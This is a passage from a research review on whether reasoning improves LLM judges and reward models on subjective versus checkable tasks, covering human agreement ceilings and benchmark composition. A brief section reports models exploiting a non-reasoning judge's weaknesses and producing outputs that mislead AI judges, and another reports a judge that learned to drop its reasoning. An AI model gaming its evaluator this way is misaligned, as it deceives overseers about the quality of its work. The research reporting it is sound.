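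Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges on a more conventional mix of preference pairs, maths and code. They told the judge to classify each task first. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem and compares the responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes and weights criteria, then applies them. Because the judge is told to solve and compare, RM-R1's success on maths can't show that judges do this without being told to. They also found that reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to turn an ordinary model into a good reasoning judge. They first had the model imitate stronger models' explanations of why the preferred response was better.

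*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge on labels from GPT-4. The judge scores both responses out of ten and gets most of its reward for picking the labelled winner, with small additional rewards for scores close to GPT-4's.

Qwen began to stop reasoning in the Netflix experiments, but not every judge trained this way does. J1's reasoning settled at around 500 tokens, and JudgeLRM's grew longer during training. But when Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped penalising badly formatted output in *Think Twice*, their judge learned to skip its reasoning and give only a verdict. Their training data included maths and code, so this shortcut isn't limited to subjective tasks.

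JudgeLRM also supports rewarding longer reasoning only when the verdict is right. When Chen, Hu and colleagues gave a small bonus for any reasoning longer than 120 tokens, whether or not the verdict was right, the judge's F1 score on human-labelled pairs fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

### What judge training improves

J1 offers the cleanest comparison because Whitehouse and colleagues tested it alongside the ordinary Llama model and an R1-distilled version, all built on the same Llama base. The R1-distilled version was trained on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's output, but not specially as a judge. The test set, PPE, has a preference part with 10,200 human votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, and a correctness part with 12,700 pairs from checkable benchmarks.

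| Judge | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |

At 70B, reasoning learned from DeepSeek-R1 added 5.4 points on correctness and 0.2 on preference, as the training-transfer explanation predicts. If that explanation is right, training in judging should also raise the preference score. But J1, which was trained to judge, gained 7.2 points on correctness, including 12.9 on maths, and only 0.4 on preference. With over 10,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about half a point, so a gain of two points would have been visible.

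In the small 8B models, by contrast, both kinds of training improved judging of preference almost as much as judging of correctness. But the plain 8B model changed its verdict on 44% of the correctness pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, so training may have helped by making its verdicts more consistent.

The flat result at 70B has at least three possible causes. Reasoning may not help predict these votes. J1 may have learned too little about taste from its artificial pairs. Or the votes may be too inconsistent for a better judge to score much higher. The full DeepSeek-R1, nearly ten times the size of J1, reached only 68.0.

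Whitehouse and colleagues are more optimistic, because J1 70B beat DeepSeek-R1 on two RewardBench categories that they class as non-verifiable, scoring 90.1 against 83.6 on Chat Hard and 91.9 against 86.4 on safety. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on maths and code. The untrained Llama scored about 77 on both Chat Hard and safety, so J1's improvement is large. But Chat Hard focuses on following instructions, which is close to what J1 learned from its artificial pairs. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep. The result shows that training in judging can add something that general reasoning lacks, but it doesn't show that J1 has better taste.

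In RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues made the comparison in the other direction. They trained one 14B judge from an ordinary chat model and another from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and both then went through reinforcement learning on preference pairs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences in content and resist differences in style, the distilled version scored far higher on maths (90.5 against 75.4) but lower on chat (71.8 against 75.6). On RMB, another broad benchmark, the distilled version scored lower at 7B, 14B and 32B. Earlier training in long general reasoning seems to have helped with maths and slightly hurt elsewhere, and training on preferences didn't erase the difference. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because only the judge that started as a chat model had also been trained to imitate explanations written for judging.

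Chen, Hu and colleagues divided human-labelled pairs into five areas of use, rather than into subjective and checkable pairs, and estimated the share in each area that needed reasoning to judge. They compared their judge, JudgeLRM, with one trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts without reasoning first. JudgeLRM's advantage in F1 grew steadily with that share, from zero where 7% of pairs needed reasoning to 4.5 points where 29% did.

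This pattern rests on only five areas and on a language model's ratings of which pairs need reasoning. In one published example, the task is to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two responses are x = 2 and x = 0. Both are wrong, and the three human annotators correctly called it a tie. The model rated the pair as needing little reasoning because it treated x = 2 as plainly correct, although x = 2 gives −20. It rated a comparison of two summaries of American history as needing reasoning. So JudgeLRM's advantage doesn't match the divide between checkable and subjective tasks, and it may not match the real need for reasoning either.

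*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how training a judge changes the gain from reasoning. Its judge, based on Qwen3-14B, gives an immediate verdict and can then reconsider in writing before giving a final one. Before any training, reconsidering added 2.4 points on JudgeBench's checkable pairs and 1.4 on RewardBench's mixed ones. After reinforcement learning on preference pairs, it added 11.3 points on JudgeBench but lowered the RewardBench score by 1.2.

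Training the model to judge therefore made its reasoning far more useful, but the benefit appeared on the checkable benchmark. The trained judge already got 91% of RewardBench right without reconsidering, so it had less room to improve there. Zhu and colleagues don't separate subjective pairs from checkable ones, so we can't tell whether some gained while others lost.

### Breadth and depth

Perhaps subjective tasks call for a different kind of reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained 8B judges to reason in two ways. For breadth, they collected several critiques of the same pair of responses, broke them into points and merged the points into one list covering many criteria. For depth, a model first did the user's task itself, then used its solution to assess the responses on a few criteria. Both kinds of reasoning used a similar number of tokens, so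 length can't explain much of the difference between them.

The judges trained first by imitating 9,000 examples, then by reinforcement learning on 21,000 labelled pairs, with a reward only for the correct verdict. The mixed judge imitated examples that used breadth on preference pairs and depth on correctness pairs. The table gives average accuracy across five benchmarks.

| Style of reasoning | Preference, after imitation → after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after imitation → after reinforcement learning |
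|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 → 71.0 | 70.2 → 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 → 71.0 | 72.8 → 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 78.7 |

After imitation, each style suited the task it was designed for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that breadth helps with preference and depth with correctness, and that a mismatch makes a judge worse. After reinforcement learning, breadth still hurt correctness, but the depth-only judge gained five points on preference and matched the breadth-only judge. Once a judge has been trained on verdicts, working through the user's request first evidently needn't hurt it on preference pairs.

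The mixed judge also learned to choose between the styles. It used the intended style on 73% of test pairs after imitation and on 95% after reinforcement learning, although no reward depended on style. This is good evidence that the difference between the styles is useful to the judge and isn't just the researchers' idea of how judging should work.

These results make the stronger claim less plausible, since the kind of reasoning a judge learned changed its accuracy on preference pairs. They don't measure how much reasoning itself helps, because every judge in the table reasoned. "Preference" is also a loose category here, and includes differences anyone could check. In the paper's own example of breadth succeeding, the judge prefers a Japanese response to an English one for a question asked in Japanese. On the human votes in PPE, all eight versions of the judge scored between about 58% and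 62%, so the improvement came almost entirely from the other benchmarks. J1 had the same difficulty with these votes.

### Using reasoning judges to train other models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to predict the scores that GPT-OSS-120B gives to responses. Both kinds of judge learned from the same labels, a control that the Netflix study lacked. Before this training, reasoning gave most of the judges an advantage, which the training greatly narrowed. A judge can apparently get much of the benefit of reasoning on such tasks by learning directly from the labels.

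The gap reappeared when the researchers used the judges to train other models. Models trained with a non-reasoning judge earned higher and higher scores from that judge, but GPT-OSS-120B began to rate them lower, a sign that they were exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Models trained with a reasoning judge also scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B. Judged by GPT-OSS-120B's scores, a 4B judge with reasoning produced a better model than a 14B judge without it. But some of the measured gains came from outputs that misled AI judges, not from better answers.

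To do well, the reasoning judges needed to reason at length and to have been trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone didn't work as well. Chen, Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with RM-R1. Qwen3 could already reason about maths and code before this training, so the training-transfer explanation would predict the extra benefit from imitating a judge. But GPT-OSS-120B also supplied the scores that defined success, so imitating its reasoning may help much less when the labels come from people.

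## How far people agree on subjective judgements

The human-agreement explanation depends on how often people disagree, because no judge can agree with both people when they pick different responses from the same pair. From how often people agree, we can estimate roughly the highest accuracy a judge can reach and how much smaller a real gain will look when measured against human choices.

### Measures of agreement

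Raw agreement between people, like a judge's raw accuracy, needs correcting for chance, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two people agree on 85% of the answers they mark. If each accepts half the answers, chance would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is 0.70. If each accepts 90% of them, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.17.

For scores, a weighted kappa treats a difference of one point as less serious than a difference of four. Krippendorff's alpha can do the same, and it also works with more than two raters or when each person rates only some of the items:

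α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses alpha to measure how far people agree when rating the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. It also reports that two people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other 78.1% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if they chose scores at random.

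### How often people agree

On MT-Bench's opening questions, two expert labellers agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when they were counted. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 82% and 67%. Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons, probably the closest ones.

Zheng and colleagues could not measure how often Chatbot Arena users agreed with each other, because each user votes on their own conversation. They could only compare the users' votes with those of AI judges. GPT-4 matched 64% of the users' votes when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded.

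Later studies cover a wider range of material. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large sets of chat responses, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, so equal scores counted as a tie. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked readers to choose between human and AI excerpts in the style of well-known authors. Some readers had trained on graduate creative writing (MFA) programmes.

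For *RAVEL* (2026), people with a background in writing scored AI-written texts. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers how experts and lay people rated emotional support.

| Material | Who judged | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat responses, MultiPref | 4 people per pair | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
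| Chat responses, HelpSteer2 | 3–5 people per pair | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Quality of fiction excerpts | 28 MFA-trained readers | Not allowed | Kappa 0.41 |
| Quality of fiction excerpts | 516 general readers | Not allowed | Kappa 0.08 |
| AI-written texts | 36 writing experts, 2 per text | Scores | Kappa 0.71 |
| Professional work | Experts in each occupation | Counted as half | 71% raw agreement |
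| Emotional support | Experts | Scores | Weighted kappa 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Emotional support | Lay people | Scores | Intraclass correlation 0.08 to 0.27 |

The measures of agreement differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall range is wide. Experts agree with each other more than lay people do in both areas where the table covers the two groups. Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Experts agreed well on whether a response soothed the user (0.80) and much less on whether it endorsed the user's view (0.40), although the second figure has a wide margin of error.

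Agreement also depends on which responses people compare, so calling a judgement subjective doesn't imply any particular level of agreement. When Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced the excerpts from prompted AI models with ones from a model trained on each author's complete works, agreement on quality among the MFA-trained readers rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two models being compared widened.

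### The ceiling for a judge

Suppose that in every pair there is one response that most people would prefer. Each annotator picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both reject it, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two people agree on 66% of pairs, each picks the response that most people prefer about 78% of the time. A perfect judge, which always picks that response, would therefore match about 78% of labels that each come from one person. This is higher than 66% because only one of the two verdicts being compared contains random error.

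Now take a judge that picks the majority's choice on a share q of the pairs. It matches the label if both pick the majority's choice or both miss it, so its measured accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

If reasoning raises q by 10 points, measured accuracy rises by only 10(2p − 1), or about 5.7 points.

The smaller gain is also harder to detect, because the random variation around it stays about the same. Whenever reasoning changes a verdict, the judge gains or loses one match with the labels, however noisy they are. Detecting an effect 0.57 times as large therefore takes about three times as many pairs (1/0.57²). For example, if reasoning corrects 15 verdicts in every hundred and makes 5 correct ones wrong, researchers need about 150 pairs with perfect labels, but nearly 500 with these noisy ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

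| Agreement between two people | Highest accuracy against single labels | A true 10-point gain appears as | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (MT-Bench experts, no ties) | 89% | 7.9 points | 1.6 times |
| 71% (experts in *GDPval*) | 82% | 6.5 points | 2.4 times |
| 66% | 78% | 5.7 points | 3.1 times |
| 54% (general readers of fiction) | 64% | 2.8 points | 12.5 times |

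The 54% comes from the general readers' kappa of 0.08. When people choose two options about equally often, kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. The *GDPval* row is approximate because the formula doesn't allow for ties.

Using majority labels raises the highest accuracy a judge can be expected to reach. If annotators agree 66% of the time, the majority of three picks the generally preferred response 88% of the time, and the majority of five does so 93% of the time. A 10-point gain would then appear as 7.6 points with three annotators or 8.6 points with five.

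The least realistic assumption is that p is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 32% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 66% of the time, but no judge could match more than 66% of the labels, and collecting more labels wouldn't help with the evenly split pairs. So when people agree 66% of the time, the ceiling on how often a judge can match their labels is between 66% and 78%.

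Researchers need many labels per pair to narrow that range, because three people will agree unanimously a quarter of the time by chance on a pair where opinion is evenly split. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a related bias in ceilings estimated from only a few labels per item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) offers much better data for this purpose, with 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests.

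### What disagreement can't explain

As long as the probability p that an annotator picks the majority's choice is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, so random disagreement can't turn a gain into a loss. The gain will still show up in a large enough sample.

The small losses that Dong and colleagues found in the Netflix experiments therefore need another cause, if they are real. The scores are macro-F1, so the formula for accuracy doesn't apply exactly, but random label errors would probably have made the losses look smaller.

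The rule has two exceptions. One arises when people agree much more on some pairs than on others. Suppose reasoning corrects ten verdicts on pairs where p is 0.55 but turns four correct verdicts into wrong ones on pairs where p is 0.95. The judge now picks the majority's choice on six more pairs, but on average it matches 2.6 fewer labels. This drop is only partly an artefact, because the judge has become worse on the pairs that people find clear.

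The other exception is that labelling errors may be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that the less consistent half of annotators in one dataset rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If reasoning moved a judge towards the consistent annotators' view, the judge's accuracy against the original labels could fall.

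Disagreement between voters cannot by itself explain why J1 70B gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human votes. For that, two voters would have to agree on barely more than 50% of pairs. They must agree more often, because DeepSeek-R1 matched 68% of the votes, so the highest possible match rate is at least 68%.

However, a low ceiling could have stopped J1 from improving. If the ceiling were 68%, the ordinary Llama model, at 65.9%, would already have been picking the majority's choice on about 94% of pairs. Choosing between these possibilities would require several people's votes on each pair.

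A more direct test is to keep only the pairs on which people agree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) kept the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons on which all the human votes matched. GPT-4o picked the preferred response 85.6% of the time without explaining itself first and 86.3% when it did. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.0% to 76.2% when it explained itself first.

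If noisy labels were the main thing hiding a benefit for GPT-4o, cleaner labels should have revealed more than 0.7 points, since it was still wrong about 14% of the time and had room to improve. But the "unanimous" labels are less clean than they sound. There were about 3,000 votes over 1,814 comparisons, fewer than two each, so many of these labels must rest on one person's vote. MT-Bench also mixes writing with maths and code, and GPT-4o gave only a brief explanation rather than reasoning at length.

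### How close judges are to the ceiling

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed the ceiling set by human agreement in subjective domains. A judge can exceed that ceiling and still have room to improve, because agreement between two people is usually below the true ceiling. The conclusion therefore doesn't show that reasoning has almost nothing left to improve.

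On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched 85% of the experts' votes, while experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The formula gives a ceiling of 89%, so GPT-4's 85% is close to it, and implies that GPT-4 picked the majority's choice on about 94% of pairs. However, the 85% excludes pairs on which GPT-4 declared a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed.

The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The highest agreement with experts that a grader could reach is somewhere between 71% and 82%, so this one may have been as much as 16 points below the maximum.

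Another mistake is to compare a judge with the average of several people while comparing people with each other one at a time. Averaging removes some of the individual error, so the average is easier to match than one person's scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five AI judges scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which the researchers treat as checkable, the correlation between two people was 0.474. The judges' correlation with the average of the three people was higher, at 0.519, but their correlation with one person at a time was lower, at 0.418.

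With the fairer comparison, the judges reached 88% of the human level on task quality. They reached 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations, the two criteria that the researchers call subjective.

Noise in the human scores can't explain that difference. If two people's scores correlate at r, a judge that captured everything the two share would correlate with each of them at √r. For the subjective criteria that ceiling is about 0.60, and the judges reached 0.21 and 0.24. For task quality it is 0.69, and the judges reached 0.42. The judges therefore fell further short of the ceiling on the subjective criteria. Still, whether an answer contains a hallucination is often a question of fact, so the division between checkable and subjective criteria is debatable here.

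The pattern of a judge's errors can also show whether noisy labels caused them. Random errors in the labels should make a judge look too harsh about as often as too lenient, and its apparent mistakes should cluster on items the raters disagreed on. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports neither pattern for a judge called Jev Choice. On one set of essays, 99.5% of its errors were scores below the human label. When it rated the factual accuracy of long answers, it gave the exact human score on 17.4% of the items where people were unanimous and 46.3% of those where they were split. Only 23 items were unanimous, but if noisy labels were the cause, the judge should have matched the human score more often on those items.

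Other researchers have found that AI judges fall short even where people agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain much of the gap between the people and the two AI judges tested. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), Spangher, Ho and colleagues studied how well one model can convey a concept, such as "comic voice", to another through labelled examples. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to convey.

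A judge must also be below the ceiling if another method beats it on the same labels. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences beat a majority vote of eight untrained judges. This leaves plenty of room for reasoning to help on many subjective tasks, so when it doesn't help, the ceiling is often not the reason.

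### Careless labels and differences of taste

The formula treats every departure from the majority as an error, but some people prefer shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues have some evidence on how often disagreement comes from a mistake. When an expert's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed something, while others may just have found the explanation persuasive.

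*Diverging Preferences* looks more closely at why people disagree. Annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those where everyone had at most a slight preference. Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common reasons. Errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

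In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and it wouldn't be a mistake to prefer either. However, the reasons given for people's disagreements are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

In the fiction experiment with the original prompted excerpts, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers more often preferred the AI's. More votes would make each group's label more reliable, but the two labels would still conflict. If reasoning led a judge to notice clichés and switch to the human excerpt, its accuracy would rise against the MFA-trained readers' labels and fall against the general readers' labels. This kind of mismatch could explain some apparent losses from reasoning.

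People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT requests, where one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%).

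Treating the two sessions as two annotators gives an accuracy ceiling of about 85% for the strong preferences. An AI judge that could see the user's information predicted only 59.6% of these preferences, while a simple statistical model trained on other people's choices predicted 72.8%. Both results are well below the ceiling, so people's inconsistency explains only part of the errors.

Some ratings don't reflect any preference. In a dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one annotator gave a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Other inconsistent ratings involved a real conflict, such as whether a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" is balanced or evasive. Better instructions or more careful annotators might make ratings of the greeting consistent, but the neutral answer about Kanye may have no stable rating.

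If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, a judge that picks the first gives the most accurate single verdict, but that verdict doesn't show that many people disagree. A better target would be the share of people who prefer each response. Reasoning could correct a judge's estimate of that share from 90% to 60% without changing its verdict, so ordinary accuracy would show no gain. Researchers often avoid the problem by dropping contested items, as *CreativityPrism* (2025) does with creativity measures whose kappa is below 0.4.

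### Whether reasoning makes verdicts more extreme

Reasoning might help a judge consider several points of view, or it might commit the judge to one. Wang and colleagues tested this by looking at the probability a judge gives each possible score. For example, a judge might put 50% on a score of 7 and 25% each on 6 and 8.

When GPT-4o wrote a short chain of thought first, these probabilities became much more concentrated. On MT-Bench, their standard deviation fell from 0.116 to 0.041, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1. The same happened with Llama 3.1 8B and on RewardBench.

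The spread of a judge's probabilities across possible scores contains useful information. If two responses both have a most likely score of 7, the probability-weighted average score can still show which one the judge slightly favours. When that average decided the verdict, judges were more accurate without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges picked the better response directly, a chain of thought mostly helped. Some of the harm from reasoning may therefore come from how researchers turn scores into verdicts.

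Wang and colleagues used only one chain of thought per judgement. If the judge reasoned ten times and reached several different scores, the overall spread could be much wider. They also tested older models with short explanations, so a thinking mode might behave differently.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what share of people would choose each label. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without a chain of thought, with DeepSeek-R1 and models distilled from it. Their five datasets included preferences between chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. They conclude that reasoning learned through RLVR harms predictions when people are divided, while a prompted chain of thought helps.

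The figures for HelpSteer2 are less clear. On the pairs that divided people most, with no worked examples in the prompt, ordinary models' predicted share was off by an average of 0.27 without reasoning and 0.20 with a chain of thought, while the R1 models' was off by 0.24. All three did worse than always answering 50%, which could not have been off by more than 0.17 because Ni and colleagues chose pairs on which at least a third of people were in the minority. Scores on these pairs therefore mainly reflect how close a model's predictions stay to 50%.

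On a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinary models predicted the majority's choice with an average F1 score of 0.718 without reasoning and 0.677 with a chain of thought. The R1 models averaged 0.705. So a chain of thought made the ordinary models slightly worse at predicting the majority's choice, although it improved their estimates of how divided people were on contested pairs.

Ni and colleagues also read a sample of outputs on hate speech and emotion where DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's output focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. The reasoning model's approach would suit a task with one correct answer, which fits the training-transfer explanation, but the two models' training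 differs in more than RLVR.

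## What judge benchmarks contain and leave out

According to the benchmark-composition explanation, reasoning seems to do so little for judgements of taste because the standard benchmarks leave out subjective pairs. Noisy labels can shrink the measured gain on such pairs, but without the pairs there is no gain to measure. The explanation is largely right about what the standard benchmarks contain, but a few newer benchmarks consist mostly of subjective items, and no large gain appears there either.

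### What the main benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs for testing reward models. Nearly half are maths or code. Each maths pair contains a reference solution and a model's wrong one, and each code pair contains a working program and one with a bug. The safety and Chat Hard pairs mostly test refusals and instruction-following. In 290 of the 358 Chat pairs, which look more like a test of preference, the response marked as better was the one from a stronger model. In the other 68, it was the one GPT-4 scored higher. The designers then checked the pairs by hand.

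Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2* by offering four responses in most categories, so a judge that guesses is right 25% of the time. They avoided human preference labels because such labels are subjective. The category closest to ordinary chat is Focus, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different request. For example, when a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers discuss its environmental effects or the change in public opinion.

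*RM-Bench* (2024) treats style as interference, and even leading reward models did little or no better than chance when style was misleading. Chen, Li and colleagues count only 129 chat items among its 1,327. PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), combines response pairs judged on correctness with votes from real users.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other texts that average about 9,250 tokens. Experts supplied most of the labels.

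In the table, a label is checkable if the question has a known answer or a program can test the response. The last column gives strong results with their year. Scores keep rising, so these may not be current records.

| Benchmark | Items | Checkable labels | Source of the other labels | Strong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 48% | Refusal rules, instruction checks, stronger against weaker models | 91% (2026) |
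| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 24% | Two language models' agreement on facts, refusal rules, deliberately off-topic answers | 84.1% (2025) |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 57% | Refusal rules, subtle differences in content | Maths 90.5%, chat 75.6% (2025) |
| PPE, as used to test J1 | About 22,900 | 55% | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | Correctness 72.9%, votes 68.0% (2025) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 100% | None | 96.4% (2026) |
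| LongJudgeBench | 1,944 | 16% | Experts' scores, rankings and preferences | 67.4% (2026) |

A quarter of the items in RewardBench 2 concern factual errors, and about half concern refusals or staying on topic, so its low figure doesn't make it a test of taste. Only PPE and LongJudgeBench contain a large share of items whose labels record what people preferred.

Researchers still use the older sets. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests reward models on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. To develop its method, it sets aside 100 items from each RewardBench 2 category it uses, which leaves only 60 test items on following precise instructions.

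### Why designers prefer known answers

Tasks with known answers are cheap to label. The method Tan and colleagues used for JudgeBench can turn any dataset with answers and an automatic check into pairs for a judge. By contrast, expert annotation of 640 research reports for LongJudgeBench cost about $2,260, or roughly $3.50 per report. The 11 annotators for WritingPreferenceBench, a set of creative writing pairs, each needed eight hours of training.

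Known answers also don't depend on who does the rating. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%. The actual limit may be higher, since the best reward models averaged about 75% on the mix of older datasets in their tests, but the disagreement makes high scores hard to interpret.

The third reason is that problems can be too hard for raters to judge. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers can't reliably check difficult code or proofs in the time they have, and may pick the longer or more plausible answer instead. A good test suite, by contrast, remains valid however hard the problem is.

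A benchmark like JudgeBench measures only correctness. Tan and colleagues rank style last among the criteria for judging answers, but they don't dismiss it. Style doesn't decide any of JudgeBench's comparisons, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a judge can choose well between two correct answers.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when researchers used them to train other models on human preferences. Public test data can also leak into training. Tan and colleagues suspect that such leakage explains scores of up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and code, because developers often train reward models on the dataset its maths pairs come from.

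Malik and colleagues offer some evidence for correctness benchmarks. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2. But six of the seven tests have checkable answers, so the correlation mostly shows that a checkable benchmark predicts performance on checkable tasks. Focus scores were less predictive, which they attribute to the lack of any test that measures the same skill directly. A designer who chose items by how well they predicted results on these tests would tend to discard subjective ones.

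Across 17 of the researchers' own reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 also correlated at 0.89 with scores on PPE's human votes. Better-trained models tend to do better on both correctness and taste, so this correlation doesn't show that correctness is a good substitute for taste.

### How a benchmark could hide a gain

If researchers report only a total, a gain in a small category almost disappears. With thinking on, the 4B Qwen3 judge described earlier gained 1.0 point on RewardBench's Chat pairs, 18.7 on Chat Hard, 3.5 on safety, and 19.0 on maths and code. Counting every pair equally, its total gain was

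(358 × 1.0 + 456 × 18.7 + 740 × 3.5 + 1,431 × 19.0) / 2,985 ≈ 13.0 points

If thinking had corrected every remaining error on Chat, the gain there would have been 4.9 points, but the total gain would have risen only to 13.4. Weighting the four categories equally gives a total gain of 10.6 points from the same verdicts. Someone comparing totals from two benchmarks could therefore mistake a difference in their contents for a difference in how much reasoning helps.

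RewardBench originally included a section of over 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets, far more than its main categories contained. Lambert and colleagues gave this section half the weight of any other, citing noise and poorly defined tasks, so it contributed a ninth of the overall score. The Qwen3 results above exclude it.

However, the weights can't create a gap between categories that researchers report separately. The 18-point gap between Chat and the maths and code items would be the same whether Chat made up 12% of the benchmark or 90%. Zhang and colleagues reported their gains by category, so the mix of items can't have produced the pattern they found. The mix can only make the gain in a small category harder to measure precisely.

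Benchmarks can also hide a gain from reasoning by using pairs that judges already get right. By 2024, 18 of the 20 best open models on RewardBench scored above 90% on its Chat pairs, and one scored 99.4%. Such scores are almost inevitable because the set includes pairs that a judge can get right without reasoning. A hundred pairs compare responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Another 28 compare responses that GPT-4 had scored 10 out of 10 with responses it had scored 1, often for being repetitive or gibberish.

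Designers also remove pairs on which people disagree. Lambert and colleagues told their reviewers that fewer samples were better than contradictory ones, and Malik and colleagues were cautious about safety questions on which users might differ. This may not hide a gain from reasoning, because cleaner labels make any gain on the remaining pairs easier to see. But reasoning could plausibly help mainly on close pairs, where, say, two people in three prefer the same response, and removing those pairs would hide the gain.

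RewardBench 2 has a Ties category, with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", in which a reward model loses marks if its scores for the correct answers differ too widely. This is sensible for colours, but it means that a judge does better on the items with several good answers if it is indifferent between them.

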